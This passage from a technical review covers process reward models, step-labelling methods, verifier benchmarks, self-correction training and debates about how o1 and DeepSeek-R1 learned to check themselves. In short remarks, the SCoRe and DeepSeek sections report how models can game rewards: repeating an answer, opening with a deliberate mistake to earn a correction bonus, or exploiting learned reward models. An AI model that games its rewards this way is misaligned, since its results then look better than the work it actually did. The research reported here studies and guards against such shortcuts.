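where $c$ is the success rate at the point where the completion began and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. The team set $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.9$ and $L=500$. A failed completion of 500 tokens scores 0.83 if seven out of eight attempts from the same point succeed, but 0.49 if only one does. (A second term favours parts of the tree that the search has rarely visited.) The idea follows the "convincing wrong-answer solutions" of Lightman and colleagues, since a failure from a promising position contains a mistake that the model could have avoided.

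With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which the team used 1.5 million. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) changed the search to choose its starting point by the problem's difficulty instead of always starting in the middle, because difficulty correlated strongly with the position of the first error in 22,000 faulty solutions.

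Luo and colleagues tested their PRM by using its scores to weight a majority vote over 64 solutions. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

| Weights for the vote | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| PRM trained on MATH-SHEPHERD | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| PRM trained on OmegaPRM labels | 69.4 | 58.2 |

The paper's main result is that Gemini Pro's score rose from 51% to 69.4%, but the 51% is for a single attempt. Voting without a verifier already gives 67.2%, so the PRM adds 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500.

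Peiyi Wang and colleagues also found that their PRM beat one trained on PRM800K. Neither result shows that automatic labels are more accurate than human ones, because the labeled solutions also differ. MATH-SHEPHERD is about four times as large as PRM800K, and its solutions come from open models like those the PRM later graded, while PRM800K's come from a GPT-4 model. Automatic labels have the practical advantage that a team can produce them for whichever generator it uses. Both methods require a known answer to every problem.

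### What a Monte Carlo label measures

Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds from there only 10% of the time. All eight completions fail with probability $0.9^8\approx0.43$, and the valid step then gets the label "wrong". The table gives this probability for other success rates and numbers of completions.

| Success rate from the step | 4 completions all fail | 8 all fail | 32 all fail |
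|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

Sampling more completions protects valid steps under the hard label but also lets more wrong steps through, because the same table applies to both. If the completer corrects a wrong step 10% of the time, the probability that at least one of eight completions succeeds, and the step is labeled "right", is 0.57. With 32 completions, it rises to 0.97. Consistent with this, Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that agreement with the human labels on GSM8K fell when they used more than four completions, which they attributed to false positives.

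Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule, and on GSM8K they moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew. But more sampling can't separate the valid step from the wrong step in this example. Both soft labels would converge to 0.10, because the label estimates the chance of success from that point, which is the same for both steps. Whether soft labels train better PRMs is unclear. Luo and colleagues measured 70.1% step accuracy with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones, while Peiyi Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference.

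Solution C from the equation example shows how the two meanings can differ. Suppose the completer always does the algebra correctly from the line it is given and never rechecks earlier lines. From C's first step, 3x + 2 = x + 14, it gets x = 6, which is wrong, so the label correctly marks an error that a check of the final answer would miss. The same happens after step 2. Step 3 makes a second mistake by dropping an x, which leaves 3x = 12, but every completion from there gives the correct answer, x = 4. The Monte Carlo labels for C's four steps are therefore wrong, wrong, right and right.

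The label also depends on the completer. A stronger model succeeds more often from valid steps, but it may also recover more often from bad ones. A completer that checks its own work well would repair many errors before reaching an answer, making them look harmless.

Binary search is more vulnerable to these mistakes than labelling every step, because one misleading check sends all later checks into the wrong half. If the midpoint is valid but all eight completions fail, OmegaPRM labels a sound step as the error. Luo and colleagues derived the search on the assumption that such errors don't occur. To make them rarer, they dropped problems that were too easy or too hard for the model. They acknowledged that the labels were noisy and that the effect on the PRM was uncertain.

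Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that researchers use the name PRM for two kinds of model. Some estimate whether a step is correct, and others estimate the probability that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call the second kind a value function. Both are valid, but a value function is a poor tool for finding the error in a proof.

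### Choosing answers and finding errors

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels generally did worse than PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. They proposed consensus filtering, which keeps training examples only where the Monte Carlo labels and a strong judging model agree.

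To see the problem, researchers needed a test of error detection itself. ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, contains solutions by various language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Each solution comes with the position of its first error, or a note that it has none. The verifier has to find that exact position or accept the solution. If $a$ is its accuracy on faulty solutions and $b$ its accuracy on sound ones, the main score is the harmonic mean,

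$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A verifier that accepts everything has $b=100\%$ but $a=0$, so it scores zero. On the GSM8K part, the MATH-SHEPHERD PRM accepted 91.7% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 32.4% of the faulty ones, which gives an F1 of 47.9. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) reports that its average over the four parts was 31.5.

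Human labels appear to do much better here. *GenPRM* reports an F1 of 62.6 on MATH problems for the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human-labeled PRM800K. Lee and colleagues list an F1 of 33.9 for the MATH-SHEPHERD PRM on the same problems, though the accuracies they list beside it imply about 29. The two PRMs started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

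In a more controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues labelled the same 80,000 solutions in several ways and trained the same small model on each version. Monte Carlo labels gave an average F1 of 27.7. Labels that also counted the change in the success rate from one step to the next, a method Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024, gave 36.6. A valid step in a hard problem may leave the chance of success at 10%, and a label based on the change doesn't penalise the step for that low chance. This supports the idea that the problem is partly what the labels measure, and not only random noise.

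On best-of-N, however, these differences nearly disappear. Gadetsky and colleagues used various PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each problem from three benchmarks. The MATH-SHEPHERD PRM and a PRM trained on PRM800K both averaged 60.4% correct answers, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues averaged 60.6%. The best PRM averaged 60.8%, but differences this small are within the variation between runs. A perfect chooser would have averaged 69.1%.

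Monte Carlo labels are good enough for best-of-N selection because researchers often rank solutions by the last step's score. Nothing is left to complete after the last step, so its Monte Carlo label is just the answer label. A PRM trained on these labels then acts much like an ORM. Best-of-N measures only whether the chosen answer is right, so it can't show how well a PRM finds errors in the reasoning.

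A PRM can also guide a search while the generator is still writing. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, the PRM scores the partial solutions, and the system extends only the best ones. The chance of success is arguably the right quantity for this purpose, but errors in the estimate do more damage. If eight partial solutions are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be 1.4 standard deviations too high, and the search makes such a choice at every step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) found that as the reasoning gets longer, noisy scores can steer the search towards dead ends and make it discard promising alternatives. The paper proposes a selection rule that allows for these errors and needs no further training of the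 PRM.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

Most of these PRMs output a score without writing out any reasoning. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers, called ThinkPRM, that write a chain of thought examining each step before judging it.

In one example, ThinkPRM checks a solution about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from a corner. According to the solution, the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, so the surface area stays at 40. ThinkPRM recalculates the original area and marks that step correct. At the next step, it checks the claim about the faces by working through what happens at the corner, then accepts it.

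The team first tried prompting existing reasoning models to do this without extra training. The results depended heavily on the prompt. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, scored between 40 and 65 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench across three prompts. Many outputs contained no usable verdict because the model got stuck in a loop, reached its output limit or started solving the problem itself.

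To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept only checks that matched the human label on every step, followed the required format and were at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contain 8,099 step verdicts, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on them. Training the 14-billion-parameter version took an hour and a half on a single GPU.

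The team compared ThinkPRM with a conventional PRM trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM used roughly 1% as many. That figure is slightly too low, because the team also needed human labels to reject the checks that failed the filter. The base models could already write long chains of reasoning, so they mainly had to learn from the 1,000 examples how to apply this ability to grading.

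The table shows how the training changed scores on ProcessBench. These scores measure only whether the verifier correctly judged a whole solution as right or wrong, so they are not comparable with scores for locating the first error. Random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH.

| Verifier | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Outputs without a usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
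| 1.5B model, prompted | 5.0 | 5.4 | 51–55% |
| 1.5B model, trained | 76.3 | 75.7 | 1–2% |
| 14B model, prompted | 72.8 | 67.8 | 13–19% |
| 14B model, trained | 87.3 | 85.7 | 2% |

The small model started well below chance, so much of its improvement must come from producing a readable verdict at all. Step labels were still important for selecting the training data. When the team ignored the steps and kept checks whose final verdict on the answer was right, it collected 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the resulting verifier was clearly worse.

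ThinkPRM also helped generators find more correct answers than the conventional PRM did. In guided search on 100 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version led by about 5 percentage points. The 14-billion-parameter version led by 8 points on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming tasks, although it was trained only on mathematics. These tests were small, so the leads amount to about five, seven and nine problems.

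The main drawback is the amount of computation each check takes. A conventional PRM scores all the steps in one pass over the solution, whereas ThinkPRM usually writes between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per check. At 3,000 tokens per check, choosing among 64 solutions takes 192,000 tokens. Longer checking can improve the verdict. Adding phrases such as "Let me double check" gave better results, as did averaging several independent checks, which worked slightly better in some cases for the same number of tokens.

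Khalifa and colleagues report two other weaknesses in ThinkPRM. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank several solutions that all look good. And once it has marked one step as wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps as wrong.

*GICA* (Amiri, V et al.) reduces the computation needed for verification by choosing which steps to check. It treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of pulls tries to find the best slot machines. Each call to the verifier is a pull. Related steps appear in several candidate solutions, so a verdict on one can provide information about others. On three mathematical benchmarks, GICA matched the accuracy of checking everything. Compared with competing bandit methods, it needed 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and 4.5 times less running time.

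### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Two methods from 2026 label steps using the probabilities that a language model assigns to certain tokens, without completions or human graders.

Gadetsky and colleagues insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure how likely the model finds these marks. For a candidate first error at step $j$, the score is

$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

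where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus after step $t$. For solution B, suppose the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 after the four steps. An error at step 3 then has a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57. No error at all has a probability of 0.12, and an error at any other step also does no better than 0.12. The method would correctly blame step 3.

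Scoring one solution at a time gives weak results, so the team puts several solutions into a single prompt, where the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a PRM to find the set of error positions that is most plausible as a whole according to the model. Giving every solution the same error position can produce a high score regardless of the content, so the team corrects for this shortcut.

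The resulting PRM, uPRM, started from a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters and trained on the solutions in PRM800K with the human labels removed. Its training also didn't require the correct answers, which Monte Carlo methods need. On best-of-8 it averaged 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on the human labels. It scored much better on ProcessBench than the untrained model, but the team acknowledges that it may lag behind the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. Its training labels can only be as good as the base model's judgement, so uPRM will probably miss errors that the base model consistently overlooks.

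Lee and colleagues instead measure how a step changes the probability of the right answer, $A$, compared with a set of $M$ plausible wrong answers, $\tilde A_m$. For a problem $q$ and step $s_i$, the label is

$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

In the equation example, with 4 as the right answer and 2 as the only wrong one, a step that doubles the probability of 4 and halves that of 2 gets a label of log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.4. A step that halves the probability of 4 and quadruples that of 2 gets a label of about −2.1. The team rescales the labels to between 0 and 1 before training.

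The wrong answers were essential, because with the right answer alone the PRM ranked correct steps below incorrect ones more often than not. With both, the method produced better PRMs than Monte Carlo labels while taking 84% less time and generating 98% fewer tokens. Its labels were noisy for the first steps of a solution, when the model is still far from an answer, so a mixed version uses completions for the first step, which reduces the time saved to 70%.

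The table gives F1 scores for locating the first error on ProcessBench. The top four rows use the same 4-billion-parameter model, so their scores are directly comparable. The bottom two use the 14-billion-parameter model of Gadetsky and colleagues.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Completions, with change in success rate | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 |
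| Answer probabilities | 49.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Answer probabilities, with completions for step 1 | 52.0 | 40.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| No training, plus and minus signs | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

All the methods do much worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. The method based on answer probabilities also keeps part of the old ambiguity, because it still measures progress towards the answer. Step 3 of solution C, which wrongly turns 3x = x + 12 into 3x = 12, would probably get a high score because it makes 4 much more likely.

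### Steps that a program can check

A formal checker avoids this ambiguity by testing whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, used one on logic puzzles. They first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Few of the proofs passed, and those that did often consisted of a single general-purpose command with little connection to the model's written reasoning.

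Their alternative, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. The model writes each step in ordinary language and adds a short record with the step's number, the earlier statements it relies on, the logical rule and the conclusion in formal notation. A record can rely on at most four earlier statements, which keeps each step small. An automatic prover then tests every step separately.

The team used the results as a reward in reinforcement learning. A solution earned 1.0 if its answer was right and every step passed, and 0.3 if the answer was right but any step failed. A wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1. The table compares this reward with one based on the answer alone. A solution counts as sound if its answer is right and its reasoning is valid throughout, as judged by a large language model.

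| Test set | Reward | Right answers | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles | Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Hard puzzles | Answer and checked steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| Extra-hard puzzles | Answer only | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Extra-hard puzzles | Answer and checked steps | 91.9% | 56.1% |

With the answer-only reward, the model answered nine out of ten hard puzzles correctly, but most of its right answers came with faulty reasoning. The team had removed the puzzles whose answer was "uncertain", so a guess between true and false was right about half the time, and the model could reach a right answer despite reasoning errors much more easily than in mathematics. Checking the steps made the reasoning far more reliable without reducing the number of right answers.

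The prover checks only the formal records, so a model can still write something invalid in the ordinary-language text beside them. The puzzles also came with their premises already written in formal notation. Most mathematical word problems don't, and if one is translated incorrectly, a prover could accept a valid solution to the wrong problem.

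## 2024: The proposal that step rewards taught models to check themselves

Before 2024, researchers mostly used prompting to get language models to correct themselves. The model answered a question, was prompted to look for mistakes, and then answered again. Several teams reported large gains, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains vanished when the model had to decide for itself whether its first answer needed changing.

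### Second thoughts made answers worse

Huang and colleagues used three prompts. They first asked the model for an answer, then asked it to review that answer and report problems, and then repeated the question with the feedback included. Each model went through up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The other models answered 200 questions from each set.

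Earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. The team repeated this setup, then tested the model without using the correct answer to decide when to stop. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with help | One round, no help | Two rounds, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
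| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | not tested | 43.5 | 36.5 |

When a model is told whether its answer is right, its accuracy can only rise, because it revises only wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question, being told that an answer is wrong also eliminates one option. Without this help, every model did worse than if it had kept its first answer. GPT-4's drops in accuracy are less certain than GPT-3.5's, since GPT-4's largest drop was 13 questions out of 200.

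GPT-3.5 kept its original GSM8K answer about three times out of four. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Different review prompts changed how much accuracy fell, but none raised it. GPT-4 Turbo's best result on GSM8K was a drop from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

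The team also found unfair comparisons in earlier work. One method, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. On a constrained writing task, an earlier study had raised its score from 44.0% to 67.0% through self-correction. A clearer first prompt reached 81.8% without self-correction, and adding self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

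### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training a model to correct itself could turn the loss into a gain. They worked mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on MATH500. The model made two attempts at each problem. Between attempts, the researchers told it that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it did.

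The team first fine-tuned the model on examples of corrected solutions. The model got better at correcting the mistakes in those examples, but not the new mistakes it made after this training, and it tended to leave its first attempt nearly unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt also led the model to change little. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, because a model can earn the full reward by solving the problem the first time and repeating its answer.

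The team's method, SCoRe, makes that shortcut less attractive. In its first stage, training rewards right second answers while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With $\alpha=2$, repairing a wrong answer adds 2 to the reward and spoiling a right one subtracts 2. Summed over both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one then earns 3, while two right answers earn only 2. In principle this could encourage the model to begin with a mistake, but first-attempt accuracy rose during training, so that doesn't seem to have happened.

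The table shows the results as percentages of all 500 problems.

| Model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points on the second attempt to a gain of 4.4. Of this improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones, so SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The trained model also had fewer wrong answers to repair, and it fixed 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training. The gain between attempts was larger in programming, where a different Gemini model went from 52.4% on its first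 attempt to 64.6% on its second.

The reward came from automatic checks of the finished answers and programs, with no step labels. But it included a bonus specifically for correction, and the model was prompted when to attempt one. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on single attempts only, the model improved at mathematics but its revisions did not help. Its first answer was right 61.8% of the time and its second 59.4%.

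### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 in the same month, September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI wrote that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try another approach when the current one isn't working. The model did this within a single chain of thought, without a second prompt. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

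In the talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, three of o1's developers, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024), went through the model's reasoning on a cipher, one of the published examples. The model counted letters, tried anagrams and simple substitutions, tested each idea and dropped those that failed. Eventually it found that each pair of coded letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For instance, "oy" stands for t, the 20th letter, because o is the 15th and y is the 25th.

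OpenAI did not disclose whether it rewarded o1's final answers, its individual steps or both. The model might also have learned from examples of corrections before reinforcement learning began. Outsiders had few chains of thought to study, because OpenAI showed users only summaries, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The company wrote that it could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning. That rules out some kinds of feedback on the chain, but OpenAI could still have rewarded mathematically sound steps.

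The announcement also reports that the AIME result rose to 93% when a verifier, described as a "learned scoring function", chose among 1,000 samples per problem. OpenAI did not specify whether this function scored steps or whole solutions. Either way, this was best-of-N selection, so the result is not evidence about the rewards o1 received in training.

Hunter Lightman, the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also worked on o1. In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a Sequoia Capital interview from soon after o1's release, he described the first signs of self-checking. The team had just trained a model with the new method, and it scored higher on mathematics tests than any of their earlier specialised systems. Lightman read its chains of thought and saw that when the model got stuck, it would write something like "Wait, this is wrong. Let me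 take a step back". He had long hoped to see a model backtrack but had doubted that one built to predict the next token ever would.

Noam Brown, another researcher on the project, recalled many discussions about how to make models backtrack and recognise mistakes. At some point the team decided to try letting the model think for longer, at least as a baseline. Brown said the abilities then developed "almost emergently". El-Kishky also listed error correction among the behaviours that emerge from reinforcement learning.

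"Emergent" here means that nobody had specifically trained the behaviour. This counts against the idea that OpenAI taught o1 to backtrack by writing corrections for it to imitate. It is weaker evidence against step rewards, because a PRM that rates steps for soundness doesn't require checks, so checking could emerge under step rewards too. The researchers were also limited in what they could reveal. At the October talk, an audience member suggested that a reward model focused on mathematics might explain o1's strengths. The speakers replied that o1 was good at much more than mathematics, and did not describe the reward.

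### Four guesses about the training

In their late 2024 lecture slides, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter tried to reconstruct the method behind OpenAI's o1 from the company's statements, conversations with experts, published research and rumours. They assumed that o1 was a single model writing one coherent chain of thought, and that it had learned its behaviours without following examples from experts. That left four possible methods, which they called "suspects".

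| Suspect | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains and train on those with the right final answer | Simple, with good results in earlier work | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning; inefficient |
| Process rewards | Let step scores guide the sampling, then train on chains with the right final answer | Step scores are effective guides | Perhaps not enough for planning; generator and guide must fit into one chain |
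| Search | Explore a tree of possible steps, record which branches succeed, and train both generator and guide | Great success in board games; can use more computation in training | Costly and complex; comments from OpenAI and rumours pointed away from it |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, search for a successful correction, and train on the whole chain | Teaches correction directly; needs only one model at the end | Complex training; little evidence so far |

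The search suspect was based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Rush and Ritter warned that learning to correct could run into the same two problems that Kumar and colleagues had met. A model may ignore the failed attempt, and its real mistakes may differ from those in its training examples.

Process rewards were an attractive explanation for self-correction. A model that detects its own bad steps looks much like a generator with a process reward model (PRM) inside it. Guess and check did not obviously explain why a model would start to correct itself, and tree search was hard to reconcile with a model that writes a single chain. OpenAI had also already shown that a language model could learn to recognise bad steps, and it owned the largest public set of human step labels.

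Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit institute AI2, proposed almost exactly this in September 2024, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. He suggested that o1's training had combined step scores with a reward for the final answer. After an error, the system could generate new continuations from the faulty step and learn from the difference in reward. Lambert argued that it would be extremely hard for a language model to correct itself without some way to grade its steps. He guessed that o1 was both a generator and a PRM, producing several candidates for each step and rating them before continuing.

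Rush and Ritter described a simpler way to combine the two. Some verifiers write out their judgements in words, so a single model could alternate between solving and judging in one stream of text. In one of OpenAI's published examples, o1 considers an answer option and then writes "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." The text would look the same whether it came from a grader that OpenAI trained into the model or the phrase became more frequent because chains containing it more often reached the right answer.

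Even the process-reward proposal relies on final answers. In Rush and Ritter's version, step scores influence which chains the model writes during training, but only chains with a correct final answer go into the training set. The procedure doesn't directly reward checking. Step scores could even make corrections rarer, because accurate scoring removes a faulty step before the model can correct it.

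In December 2024, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert now argued instead that OpenAI could have built o1 without search or a reward for every step, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. When the model reached a wrong answer, another language model might find the faulty step and suggest how to continue. Lambert admitted this was close in spirit to process rewards, although it would check some steps only after a failure. He also thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples.

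Lambert had one observation to support the new view. His team had trained Tülu 3, an open model, with outcome-reward RL and let the training run much longer than was useful. The model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in a single chain. This is suggestive, but he gave no count of these phrases and did not report whether the checks found any errors. The model may also have picked up the wording from its earlier training data.

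### Descent, cause and resemblance

The popular explanation conflates three claims that each need different evidence: that o1 builds on OpenAI's 2023 work on process supervision, that step rewards caused its self-checking, and that self-checking resembles what a process reward model does.

The easiest part of the proposal to support is that o1 descends from the earlier work on process supervision. OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 includes five of the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Ilya Sutskever and Karl Cobbe are among the 21 "foundational contributors", and Bowen Baker is listed further down. Jonathan Uesato, who led the 2022 DeepMind study, is listed under safety evaluations.

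There is also some evidence that the ideas behind o1 came partly from the 2023 work. In a talk that OpenAI posted in July 2023, Lightman noted the puzzling result that language models could learn to recognise wrong steps but kept writing them. Lightman called it an open question how to use the step labels to train models that write better solutions. So the people who later built o1 were already looking for a way to turn a model's ability to judge steps into better reasoning. To show that o1 used the 2023 method, OpenAI would have to disclose that the step labels, or a PRM trained on them, played a part in its training.

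Later accounts often go beyond this evidence. The teaching site DAIR.AI Academy has a summary, written in 2025 or later, of the paper by Lightman and colleagues. One of the summary's key points is that the work "directly influenced" o1 and o3 and a wider "push toward process-supervised reasoning". The summary gives no evidence for this influence, and a reader could easily conclude from it that OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding its reasoning steps.

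Journalists who spoke to the researchers gave a more limited account. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, from August 2025, traces o1 back to MathGen, the team on which Lightman worked. It attributes the 2023 breakthrough to a combination of language models, reinforcement learning and extra computing time for working through problems and verifying steps, but does not mention step rewards. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, says he was also on MathGen. These accounts suggest that people and goals carried over from MathGen to the later work, though the method may have changed.

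Researchers could test whether a model's self-checking resembles a PRM's scoring by comparing their behaviour, without knowing how OpenAI trained o1. They could take chains of thought with a human label on every step and see whether the model expresses doubt at the steps that people or a good PRM mark as wrong. Khalifa and colleagues' work on ThinkPRM suggests some overlap, since 1,000 examples were enough to turn existing reasoning models into good step verifiers. However, a PRM scores every step, while a model may check only a few of its own. Even a close resemblance would not show that step rewards taught the model to check itself, because two training methods can produce similar behaviour.

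The causal claim needs the most evidence. Supporting it would require showing that o1 was trained with step scores and that they made a difference. The cleanest test would train copies of one model on the same problems, with and without step rewards, and compare how often each copy checks its work and how often the checks correct an error. The form of the step reward would also matter. For example, a reward based on the scoring rules of Lightman and colleagues would do little to encourage lines that merely confirm a result.

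OpenAI's later descriptions leave it unclear whether training rewarded steps or answers. The o1 system card states that the models were trained "with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain-of-thought" (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini as "trained to think for longer before responding". OpenAI has since replaced these models, and even a full account of their training would not establish how the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models learned to check themselves.

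Experiments on open models can still test part of the causal claim. If a model learns to check its work when only its final answers earn a reward, then step rewards aren't necessary for self-checking, regardless of how OpenAI trained o1. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published such an experiment with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

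## 2025: Self-checking from rewards on final answers alone

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 along with a second one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that was closer to an experiment than a product. To make R1-Zero, the company took a model that had only learned to predict text and applied reinforcement learning to it directly, without first showing it worked solutions and without grading its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later revised and published in *Nature*, describes how DeepSeek made both models.

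### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer, but it didn't mention checking or any other strategy. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program gave each one a reward:

$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

The first part of the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for programming tasks, whether the code passed its tests. The second depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The two parts had equal weight. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to check proofs automatically.

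The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns the 16 rewards into weights as in the equation example. A sentence in which the model questions its own work therefore gets the same weight as the rest of the solution. DeepSeek used neither an ORM nor a PRM for this because it had found that generators learn to exploit trained reward models in long training runs.

Each update used 512 solutions to 32 questions. After 10,400 updates, the model had learned from about 5.3 million of its own solutions. Training used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000.

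On the 2024 AIME, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74% that OpenAI had announced for o1. A majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The solutions grew steadily longer, although longer solutions earned no extra reward.

DeepSeek reports that the model also began to reconsider its work. Three experts listed ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In the paper's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, continues for a while, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait.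 That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation.

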